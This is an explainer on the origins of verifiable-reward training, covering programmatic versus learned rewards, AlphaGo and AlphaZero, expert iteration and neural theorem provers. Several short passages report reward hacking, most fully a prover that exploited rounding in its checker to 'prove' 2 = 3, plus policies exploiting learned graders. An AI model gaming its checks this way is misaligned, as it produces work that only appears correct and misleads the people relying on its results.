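# Precursors of verifiable-reward training, from game-playing reinforcement learning to self-taught reasoning

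## What a programmatic reward is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models in which a program scores each answer. The program may compare the last number in a solution with an answer key, or run generated code against a set of tests. The name dates from November 2024, and since then AI developers have used the method at large scale to train models that reason at length before they answer, especially in mathematics and programming. The rewards are much older than the name. Researchers had already trained Go programs on wins and losses, theorem provers on whether a proof was valid, and language models on whether a worked solution ended in the right number.

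### Policy, reward and value

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more of it. The policy is the agent's way of choosing: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over actions $y$ in a situation, or state, $x$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, state the goal as finding the policy that maximises

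$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(x_t, y_t)\Big],$$

the expected sum of rewards $r$ over the time steps $t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Go the state is the board, the action is a move, and the only reward comes when the game ends. A reward of this sort, which arrives once for the result of a whole attempt, is an outcome reward.

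An outcome reward does not show which of two hundred moves won the game. Many algorithms therefore train a second predictor alongside the policy to produce a value estimate, which is a forecast, made partway through an attempt, of the reward still to come. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said that when the agent is a language model, this predictor learns from the final reward alone. Its updates carry that reward backwards through the text, so the estimates for the opening words take longest to become useful.

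A language model computes the probability of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given all the tokens before it. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. The pretrained model is already a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Liu and colleagues note that many methods simplify the problem to a single step, in which the model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $r(x, y)$, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last. The model often writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. An outcome reward scores only the answer, and that score also applies to the chain of thought that led to it.

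Because a policy is a distribution, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability 0.1, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Pass@k also matters for training, since a policy that never earns a reward has no success to reinforce.

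### An arithmetic question and an open one

A programmatic reward is one that a program, called the checker, computes from the outcome of an attempt without using a model trained on human judgements. Lambert gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey. The prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model lists eight primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. The checker uses a pattern search to extract the boxed answer and returns 1 if it equals 77. It checks only that answer, so a response that listed the wrong primes and reached 77 by luck would also earn 1.

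Beside this Lambert sets a request to explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics. No string comparison will separate a clear and helpful explanation from a muddled one. The usual remedy is a learned reward model, a neural network that developers train on human preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then looks for a score function under which those picks are likely, usually by way of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the preferred response $y_w$ beats the other, $y_l$, with probability

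$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the network scores one explanation of opportunity cost 2.3 and another 1.3, it predicts that annotators will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists as one weakness of these models that their scores are comparable only within one prompt. By contrast, a 1 from the checker means that the answer matched the key, whatever the question.

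Whether a reward is programmatic depends on how answers are scored, and the same question can be scored by a program or by a person. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a factual question asking who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that the user should consult recent sources. The annotator preferred the longer reply. An answer-matching program could also have scored the pair by searching for a surname, but it would have ignored the caveat. The preference label applies to the whole reply, so it doesn't show how much the name contributed to the annotator's choice.

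### Who writes the rule and who supplies the reference

Coded rewards involve two kinds of human work, which people sometimes lump together as "hand-specified". *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) separates them by writing the reward as $R(y, y^*)$, where $y$ is the model's response and $y^*$ is a reference answer that comes with the prompt. Somebody writes the rule $R$ once, but every problem needs its own $y^*$, which somebody has to supply.

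Game rules need no reference answer $y^*$. Once a programmer has encoded what counts as a win, the final position determines the result of every game, even over millions of games. A proof kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, is close to this because someone must state the theorem but nobody has to prove it beforehand. With an answer key, the rule only checks whether two strings are equal, and nearly all the labour goes into the reference answers, which people had to work out first.

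A test suite falls somewhere in between. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The test writer needs only those inputs and outputs, not a reference solution. Many different programs will pass, including an incorrect one that only stores the three expected values.

"No model trained on human judgements" is therefore a much weaker condition than "no human input". People can write an answer key before the model attempts a problem, and the checker can then score any number of attempts without anyone reading them. A preference label, by contrast, records someone's judgement of particular responses they have read. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that RLVR is useful only where verifiable ground truth exists. In mathematics exercises, people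 have typically written that ground truth down. A board-game system and a model trained on human-written answer keys can thus both have programmatic rewards, but only the first can have learned without human data.

### Cases near the border

Researchers in machine translation have long scored output with BLEU, a formula that counts how many short word sequences the output shares with a human reference translation and penalises output that is too short. A reward based on BLEU is programmatic because code computes it without a trained model. But BLEU is a poor test of meaning. If the reference is "The treaty does not permit transfers", the output "The treaty does permit transfers" says the opposite, yet all five of its words and three of its four word pairs appear in the reference. A correct output, "Transfers are forbidden under the treaty", shares only three of its six words and one of its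 five pairs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, and puts the F1 score, another graded measure of agreement with a reference, in the second group with unit tests and exact matching. That seems right, since "programmatic" describes how the score is computed, and a programmatic reward may verify the task very loosely.

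AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, had a programmatic reward even though it also used a learned value network. The network predicted the winner from a position, and its predictions guided the program's play. But the reward was still the result of the game, as determined by code, and the network learned from those results with no human judgement at any point.

The output of a learned verifier is not a programmatic reward. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict whether a solution is correct, using labels from an answer matcher, and then uses the network's output as the reward. Human preferences still play no part, so the reward meets the second condition of the definition, but it fails the first because written code no longer produces the score. Nobody can read the scoring rule from the network's weights, and the policy may find wrong solutions that the network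 rates highly.

A reward is more clearly not programmatic when a language model acts as the grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common arrangement, a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model assesses each criterion, and code combines the verdicts into one number. People can read the criteria, but the verdicts come from a network that learned from human text and, in most assistants, from human ratings as well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* collects the known faults of such graders, including overconfidence, sensitivity to the order of options, and vulnerability to being fooled by a single token.

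Developers also combine the two kinds of reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a software environment will return. A language-model judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and a coded rule marks it strictly right or wrong. The judge's ratings carry nine times the weight of the rule's verdict, so the reward is best described as a learned reward with a programmatic component. *Qwen-AgentWorld* credits the rule with limiting the policy's exploitation of the judge.

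### Why researchers turned to learned rewards

There are many goals that nobody knows how to write as code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed that reinforcement learning's recent successes had come in tasks with a well-specified reward function, but that many tasks have goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". One of their examples was training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation would often produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted.

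Their alternative was to let people recognise the behaviour instead of defining it. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better one. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a neural network reward function to these choices, and trained the policy on that reward while contractors kept supplying new comparisons. With about an hour of human feedback, the method taught a backflip in simulation, a behaviour for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

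The Atari games and the eight simulated robotics tasks in these experiments already had coded rewards. Christiano and colleagues hid the coded reward from the agent and used it to measure the agent's performance, aiming to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning would. On some tasks human feedback did better, and they suggested that people's choices may supply a reward with a more helpful shape.

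Later work applied the approach to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu and colleagues explain that RLHF is attractive because properties such as politeness, tone and creativity are hard to define by a single correct response, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. These are not arguments against using a checker where one is available. Lambert lists a series of projects from 2022 onwards that kept rewarding language models for correct answers, working code or valid proofs. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, its developers avoided neural reward models in its reasoning training because of their cost and because the policy could exploit them.

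### The name RLVR

The name dates from 21 November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released a family of open models and their training recipe, announced in Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024). In his own launch post, also titled *Tülu 3*, Lambert described the new training stage as ordinary RLHF with the reward model replaced by a scoring function that returns a positive reward for a correct answer. At release, the stage covered mathematics and precise instructions, which are requests that code can check, such as a minimum word count.

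According to Lambert, the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but dropped the name because a ground truth is a single reference answer. A math problem has one, but many different programs can pass the same tests, and even more responses can obey a word limit. "Verifiable" covers both situations because it refers to the rule $R$ rather than the reference $y^*$. The choice was also partly marketing, since Lambert said in Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), another podcast interview, that the team wanted four letters to match RLHF. He also traced the idea to a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that everyone just does reinforcement learning on outputs. At the time of the release, Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution that the name might still change in the paper.

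Lambert helped coin the name but mostly does not claim to have invented the method. He writes that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning", and he says the innovation is largely in doing this while the model keeps its general abilities. He also points to evidence that such training for reasoning became viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. If he is right, the new element was something other than the reward itself. It could be the training algorithm, the pretrained model it started from, or the use of one model for many tasks where each earlier system learned one. It could also be the model's ability to pass the check without doing the task, which no Go program could do under the rules of Go.

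## Win and loss as the reward in Go, chess and shogi

Programs learned board games from their own play decades before anyone trained a language model on coded rewards. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that scored each position as a weighted sum of features he had chosen and tuned the weights by playing against a copy of itself. It moved each position's score towards the score produced by looking a few moves ahead. This calculation did not use wins and losses directly, but a fixed weight on piece advantage kept the scores tied to the aim of the game. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used the game's result to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s. Its neural network forecast the winner from each position, and training moved each forecast towards the next one and the last towards the actual result. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human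 Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trace this technique, temporal-difference learning, back to a checkers program, and note that the earlier self-play programs in backgammon, checkers and chess all relied on handcrafted input features.

### AlphaGo: human moves first, results second

Go was harder. Silver, Huang and colleagues note in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No program can search every sequence of moves to the end of the game. A good policy lets it consider fewer moves in each position, and a good value estimate lets it stop searching earlier, but many researchers thought a usable value estimate for Go was out of reach. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned both in three stages.

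The first stage used no reward. The team took 30 million positions from games on an online Go server and trained a 13-layer network to raise the probability it gave to the human player's move. On positions held out from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result other groups had published.

The second stage started from a copy of this network and used only the results of games. The reward was zero until the game ended, and then the outcome $z$ was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. After each game, training changed the network's weights $\rho$ at every time step $t$ according to

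$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the move played in position $s_t$. This is a policy gradient, a rule that raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed. It is crude when applied to a single game. Every move the winner made becomes more likely, blunders included, and every move the loser made becomes less likely. The rule works because blunders turn up more often in lost games than in won ones, so over many games the pushes in the wrong direction cancel.

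The refined network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it started from. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without lookahead, while Pachi simulated 100,000 games for each move. During training, the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because playing only against its current version could have made it overfit to that one style of play.

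For the third stage, the team trained a separate value network to predict $z$ from a position. They first trained it on whole games, and it generalised poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone, and the hundreds of positions in a long game all share one result, so the network could memorise the results of individual games. Self-play could supply as many games as the method needed, so the team generated 30 million new games and trained on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

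AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. The search played better when the imitation network proposed moves than when the stronger refined network did. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. Training on game results therefore helped the finished program mainly through the value network, which had learned from the refined network's games. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

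### AlphaGo Zero: learning from its own search

AlphaGo Zero removed human games from training. It started with random weights and used a single network with two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move and $v$ is the predicted outcome for the player to move. The larger change was making search part of the training loop.

The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move $a$ with the highest value of

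$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} .$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ counts the visits so far, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once. If the game is over, the search uses the result under the rules instead. It includes this value in the average $Q$ of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

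Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $c$ be 1. After 100 simulations, A has 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, B has 25 visits and an average of 0.25, and C has 15 visits and an average of 0. The formula gives A a score of $0.10 + 0.5 \times 10/61$, or 0.18. B scores 0.37 and C scores 0.13, so the next simulation goes through B, even though the network gave A the highest probability. If the averages stay the same, then after 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero ran for each move, the visit counts will be roughly 128, 1,440 and 32. Dividing by the total gives the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.08, 0.90, 0.02)$.

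The search has raised the move's probability from 30% to 90% by exploring the positions that follow it. Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator because moves chosen using its probabilities are usually much stronger than those chosen using the network's own. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the program chose moves at random in proportion to their visit counts to add variety. After that, it chose the most visited move. Random noise added to the network's probabilities for the current position ensured that the search could try any legal move.

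At the end the program scored the game and stored, for every position in it, the triple $(s, \boldsymbol{\pi}, z)$. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the forecast error. The second, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third penalizes large weights to discourage overfitting, with $c'$ set to 0.0001. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate. This alternation between a slow procedure that finds better moves and a fast policy that imitates them is an instance of expert iteration.

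### The loss for one position

In the invented position, let the network's forecast be $v = 0.2$, and let the player to move go on to win, so that $z = +1$. The forecast error is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The cross-entropy, with natural logarithms, is

$$-(0.08 \ln 0.5 + 0.90 \ln 0.3 + 0.02 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.06 + 1.08 + 0.03 = 1.17 .$$

Without the weight penalty, the loss is 1.81. Almost all of the second term comes from B, because the search gives it a probability of 90% and the network gives it only 30%. A training step will therefore raise B's probability at the expense of A and C, and raise $v$. Even if $\mathbf{p}$ equalled $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ exactly, the cross-entropy would be 0.38, its minimum for these search probabilities.

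If the same player loses, the forecast error becomes $(-1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.44$ and the total loss becomes 2.61, but the cross-entropy is still 1.17. The network therefore learns to play B whether or not the player won. Under AlphaGo's policy gradient, losing the game would have made B less likely. In AlphaGo Zero, the result affects the policy indirectly. Training on $z$ corrects $v$, the corrected $v$ changes which continuations look good in later searches, and those searches provide new targets for $\mathbf{p}$.

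The result of a single game is a noisy measure of how good a position is, but minimizing the squared error averages the results over many games. If the player to move wins 60% of games from positions that the network cannot distinguish and loses the rest, the prediction with the smallest average error is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2$.

AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), uses the same loss with minor changes. Go games end in a win or a loss, but chess and shogi (Japanese chess) also allow draws, so $z$ can be −1, 0 or +1 and $v$ estimates the expected outcome. AlphaGo Zero enlarged its training data eightfold by rotating and reflecting the board, which AlphaZero could not do because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaGo Zero also used a new network to generate games only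 after it had beaten the previous best network in more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with its latest weights.

### What the programs achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million self-play games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same conditions as the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's machine-learning chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

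The team also trained a network of the same design on human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, with 60.4% accuracy on its test set. The self-taught player still learned to beat it within the first 24 hours of training, so agreement with experts was evidently a poor proxy for winning.

A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

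| Player | Training began from | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | random weights | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | human games | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | random weights | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games. The result does not isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also kept handcrafted input features and an older method of evaluating positions by quickly playing them out to the end.

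The last row of the table shows how much of the strength depended on search during play. The network alone, choosing its most probable move, was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion, but it was 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search. The Elo formula implies that it would win about one in 200,000 games against the version with search, though the formula is unreliable for gaps that large.

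AlphaZero extended the method to games with a long tradition of specialised programs. The developers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. Chess training took about nine hours on roughly 5,000 chips. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games for chess. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the world-champion chess program of 2016, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring about 57% with each draw counted as half a point. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

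The preprint's chess match allowed one minute per move. For the journal version, the team gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores as in the championship, and held further matches against a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won every match by a large margin. The hardware remained hard to compare because Stockfish could not use the chips AlphaZero ran on. Still, AlphaZero won while searching far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

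### Why one number per game was enough

A win or a loss takes one bit to record, so the results of all 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run would fit in about 600 kilobytes. An earlier Go program, RLGO, also learned from wins and losses in self-play. It predicted the winner using a weighted sum of small stone patterns and reached only a weak amateur level, so neither the reward nor self-play alone can explain AlphaGo Zero's jump in strength.

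The network design is part of the explanation. Using a fixed set of self-play games, Silver and colleagues found that replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a newer one from image recognition added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

The rules of the game also make a perfect simulator. Given a position and a move, the program can compute the exact next position, which moves are legal and whether the game is over. AlphaGo Zero could therefore try 1,600 continuations before each move without affecting the real game, and it could play millions of games using only computing time. A robot learning to cook has no exact simulator of its kitchen. Search was of some use even at the start of training, when the player was random, because simulations near the end of a game reached finished positions that the rules could score.

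Self-play also supplied an opponent of the right strength. A random player that faced only champions would lose every game. Its value network would learn to predict −1 everywhere, and the results would not show which of its moves were less bad than the rest. A game with even odds yields one bit of information, while a game that the learner wins once in a thousand tries yields about 0.01 bits on average. When a program plays itself, every decisive game has a winner and a loser, so half the moves are labeled +1 and half −1, however weak or strong the program is. The opponent also improves at the same pace as the learner, whereas a fixed set of exercises may all be too hard for a policy at first and too easy later.

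Earlier chess programs had needed more built-in knowledge. KnightCap, which reached human master level after training against a strong computer opponent, started with piece values that people had set by hand. AlphaGo Zero could start by playing randomly because its first opponent also played randomly.

The learned value then helped assign credit for a game's result to individual moves. In a 200-move game, the result sets $z$ to +1 for every position where the eventual winner is to move and −1 for every position where the loser is, even those before the decisive mistake. But similar positions also occur in other games with other results, and the network's forecast settles near the average. If the forecast for a player falls from 0.3 to −0.4 after that player moves, the move was probably bad, and a search can detect this without playing the game out. The search probabilities also provided a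 training target for every move.

These conditions are uncommon. Silver and colleagues say the approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing on the board is hidden.

### A coded reward and a learned evaluation

Older chess programs relied on hand-written code even more than AlphaZero did, and they used it to evaluate positions, which AlphaZero did not. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the 2016 version of Stockfish both judged positions by features that experts had designed. Silver and colleagues list Stockfish's features, which include the value, placement and mobility of the pieces, pawn structure, king safety, and the advantage of holding both bishops. Each feature $\phi_i$ had a weight $w_i$, which the developers tuned partly by hand and partly automatically, and the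 evaluation was the sum $\phi(s)^{\top}w$. Stockfish combined this evaluation with a deep search that used many chess-specific shortcuts, a book of openings, and tables with the best move in every position of six or fewer pieces.

The same approach had failed in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no scientist found successful heuristics for such a subtle game, so programs had to learn from game records or self-play.

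A hand-written evaluation is a guess about who will win. A rule that a knight and a bishop are worth more than a rook, for example, will mislead a program in some positions unless it searches deeper. The reward in these games is also hand-written, but it can't be wrong in this way, because the rules of chess define checkmate as a win. Of the two, AlphaZero needed only the reward, and it learned its evaluation from the results of games. In several games it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that its evaluation depended more on context than the rule-based evaluations of earlier programs did. If the developers had rewarded it for capturing pieces instead, it might well have learned to capture them even when doing so lost the game.

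The developers still had to make choices in defining the reward. Human players stop a Go game when they agree on who owns which area, and the usual scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the borders are settled. A program playing at random may stop before then, so the AlphaGo Zero team trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that a program can apply to any final position. They used Chinese scoring for the test matches. They also ended games after 722 moves. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's developers counted a game as drawn if it went on too long.

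Resignation was another exception. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned a self-play game when its search value fell below a threshold. The learned evaluation, rather than a finished board, then determined $z$. If the network wrongly evaluated a type of position as lost, it could have produced training data that reinforced the error. To guard against this, the team disabled resignation in 10% of games and used those games to set the threshold so that the program would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

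## Expert iteration, from board games to proof checking

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, independently arrived at AlphaGo Zero's training loop and named the general method expert iteration. They applied it to the game of Hex, on a board of 81 cells, and estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation for training. According to a footnote in their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, they published a first version, which had only policy networks, after DeepMind had submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared. By then they had also developed value networks, which they published later.

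### Apprentice and expert

The method pairs a fast player with a slow one. The apprentice is a neural network that chooses a move without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that uses the apprentice's probabilities to decide which moves to explore. Write $\hat\pi_i$ for the apprentice after round $i$ and $\pi^*_i$ for the expert built from it. Round $i$ has four steps:

1. The apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ plays against itself, which yields a set of positions $S_i$.
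2. The expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ searches from each position in $S_i$ and records a target, such as the move it prefers.
3. Training fits a new apprentice $\hat\pi_i$ to these positions and targets.
4. The new apprentice takes over the guidance of the search, which gives a new expert $\pi^*_i$.

The search supplies the reward by using the game's rules to score the simulated games it finishes, so the reward is not listed separately.

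Plain imitation learning has the first three steps but not the fourth. Its teacher is a person or a fixed program, so an apprentice that has caught up has nothing more to copy. DAgger, an established imitation method, keeps collecting positions that the apprentice reaches and asks the same teacher what to do in each. Anthony and colleagues describe an online form of expert iteration that pools the data from all rounds. They note that it reduces to DAgger if the expert stops improving.

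A policy gradient can reinforce a good move only after the network has played it. In expert iteration, the search can find a move that the network rates as unlikely, and training then makes the network likely to play it. The search also considers several replies to each move, so its plans do not overfit to one opponent. Each round can raise the apprentice at most to the expert's level, and how close it gets depends on how accurately it imitates the expert.

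### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the north and south edges with a chain of stones, White tries to connect the west and east edges, and only one of them can succeed.

Anthony and colleagues first tested imitation alone. Their teacher was a plain Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each simulated game with random moves. They recorded its searches from 100,000 positions and trained two networks on them. One learned to predict only the chosen move $a^*$, with the loss $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$. The other learned to predict the share of simulations that went to each move, with the cross-entropy loss that AlphaGo Zero also used for its policy.

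Suppose the search splits its simulations 5,100 to 4,900 between moves A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. The first loss is 2.30, and it would still be 2.30 if the split were 9,900 to 100, although the network's error would then be far more serious. The second loss rises from 1.23 in the close case to 2.28 in the lopsided one, so training with it concentrates on the more serious errors.

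The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on distributions was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games. Three more batches of 100,000 positions added another 120 points. The resulting network, which does no search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate.

The researchers then used this network to guide the search. As in AlphaGo Zero, each move's score included a bonus that grew with the network's probability for the move and shrank with every visit. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain search, though evaluating the network made each simulation take twice as long. For comparison, plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search.

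Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the policy gradient rule used in AlphaGo's second training stage. They started both methods from the best imitation network, used the same architecture, and averaged five runs of each. Expert iteration produced stronger policies for the same number of network evaluations, improved in every round, and varied little between runs. Its online form did substantially better than the form that started each round with a new dataset. Counting network evaluations somewhat favours expert iteration, because it leaves out the computation used for random playouts in that method's searches.

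A longer run, which added a value network partway through, generated nearly 8 million expert moves. Apprentices from late in this run comfortably beat earlier experts, even though the apprentices did not search. The final program played MoHex 1.0, the newest version the researchers could obtain. Versions of MoHex, which uses a hand-made theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves, had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. With 10,000 simulations per move, the final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 with the same number, and 59.3% when MoHex 1.0 had 100,000. MoHex 2.0 was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on an 11×11 board, and tournament games use boards of that size or larger.

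### A proof kernel as the checker

In formal mathematics, the checker is the kernel of a proof assistant, a system in which people write proofs in a formal language. Metamath is one of the simplest. Its kernel needs only a few hundred lines of code because every proof step is a substitution into an axiom or an earlier theorem.

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) illustrates this with a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. The first step applies the theorem that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, with 4 + 1 as the third. The kernel confirms that the theorem's conclusion, after substitution, matches the goal. Two subgoals remain: 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5, which closes that branch. The expression 4 + 1 is not in the original goal, so the prover has to supply it. Polu and Sutskever turned to language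 models because automated provers had been weak at generating new terms of this kind.

Lean, a newer system, has larger steps called tactics, which are small programs that can finish a whole calculation at once. A tactic with a bug can build a faulty proof, but Lean's kernel checks every proof, so the bug cannot get a false theorem accepted.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that exploited a flaw in its proof checker. The researchers had built a small environment for proving identities, and early versions used approximate arithmetic to check statements without variables. The model found a "proof" that 2 = 3. It applied the exponential function to both sides twice, changed the signs, and applied the exponential once more. The left side became $e^{-e^{e^2}}$, roughly $e^{-1618}$, and the right side was even smaller.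 The computer rounded both to zero and accepted the equation. The model could prove any statement with such tricks until the researchers restricted the automatic check to exact arithmetic on rational numbers.

Proof search differs from Go and Hex in three ways. A position on a 9×9 Hex board has at most 81 moves, while a prover has infinitely many possible tactics and can only sample some of them from a policy. A step that splits a goal into subgoals helps only if the prover can prove all of them. A prover also lacks the evenly matched opponent that self-play provides in board games.

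### From GPT-f to HyperTree Proof Search

OpenAI's GPT-f, the prover that Polu and Sutskever built for Metamath, started from a language model pretrained on web text and then on mathematics and code. They fine-tuned it on human proofs from Metamath's library of about 38,000 theorems. The largest iterated version had 774 million parameters. To prove a theorem, the program keeps a queue of open goals. It takes the goal that the model reached with the highest total probability, samples 32 steps for it, and adds the subgoals of every valid step to the queue. A standard search expands 128 goals.

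After attempting every theorem in the training set, the researchers added the complete proofs they found to the human proofs used to train the policy. They also trained a value function on every goal the search had visited, labeled by whether the search had resolved it. In the next round, they used this value function to order the search queue.

Pretraining raised GPT-f's success rate on validation theorems from 31.6% to 42.6%, and two rounds of the loop raised it to 47.2%. With a larger search budget, the final model proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier prover. Most of that margin did not come from the loop, since a much smaller network with neither pretraining nor the loop had already reached 29.2% on the validation set. GPT-f also found 23 proofs shorter than the existing ones, and the Metamath community accepted them into its library.

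In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) moved the method to Lean and addressed the lack of an opponent in theorem proving. They argued that self-play mainly supplies a curriculum, and that statements of varied difficulty could do the same. These statements need no proofs, so they are much easier to write. The model again had 774 million parameters, but its value function now predicted the length of the remaining proof, so the search favoured goals with short predicted proofs. In each round, the program attempted every statement, added the successful searches to those from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the original model on all of them. It used unproved goals from successful searches as negative examples and discarded failed searches.

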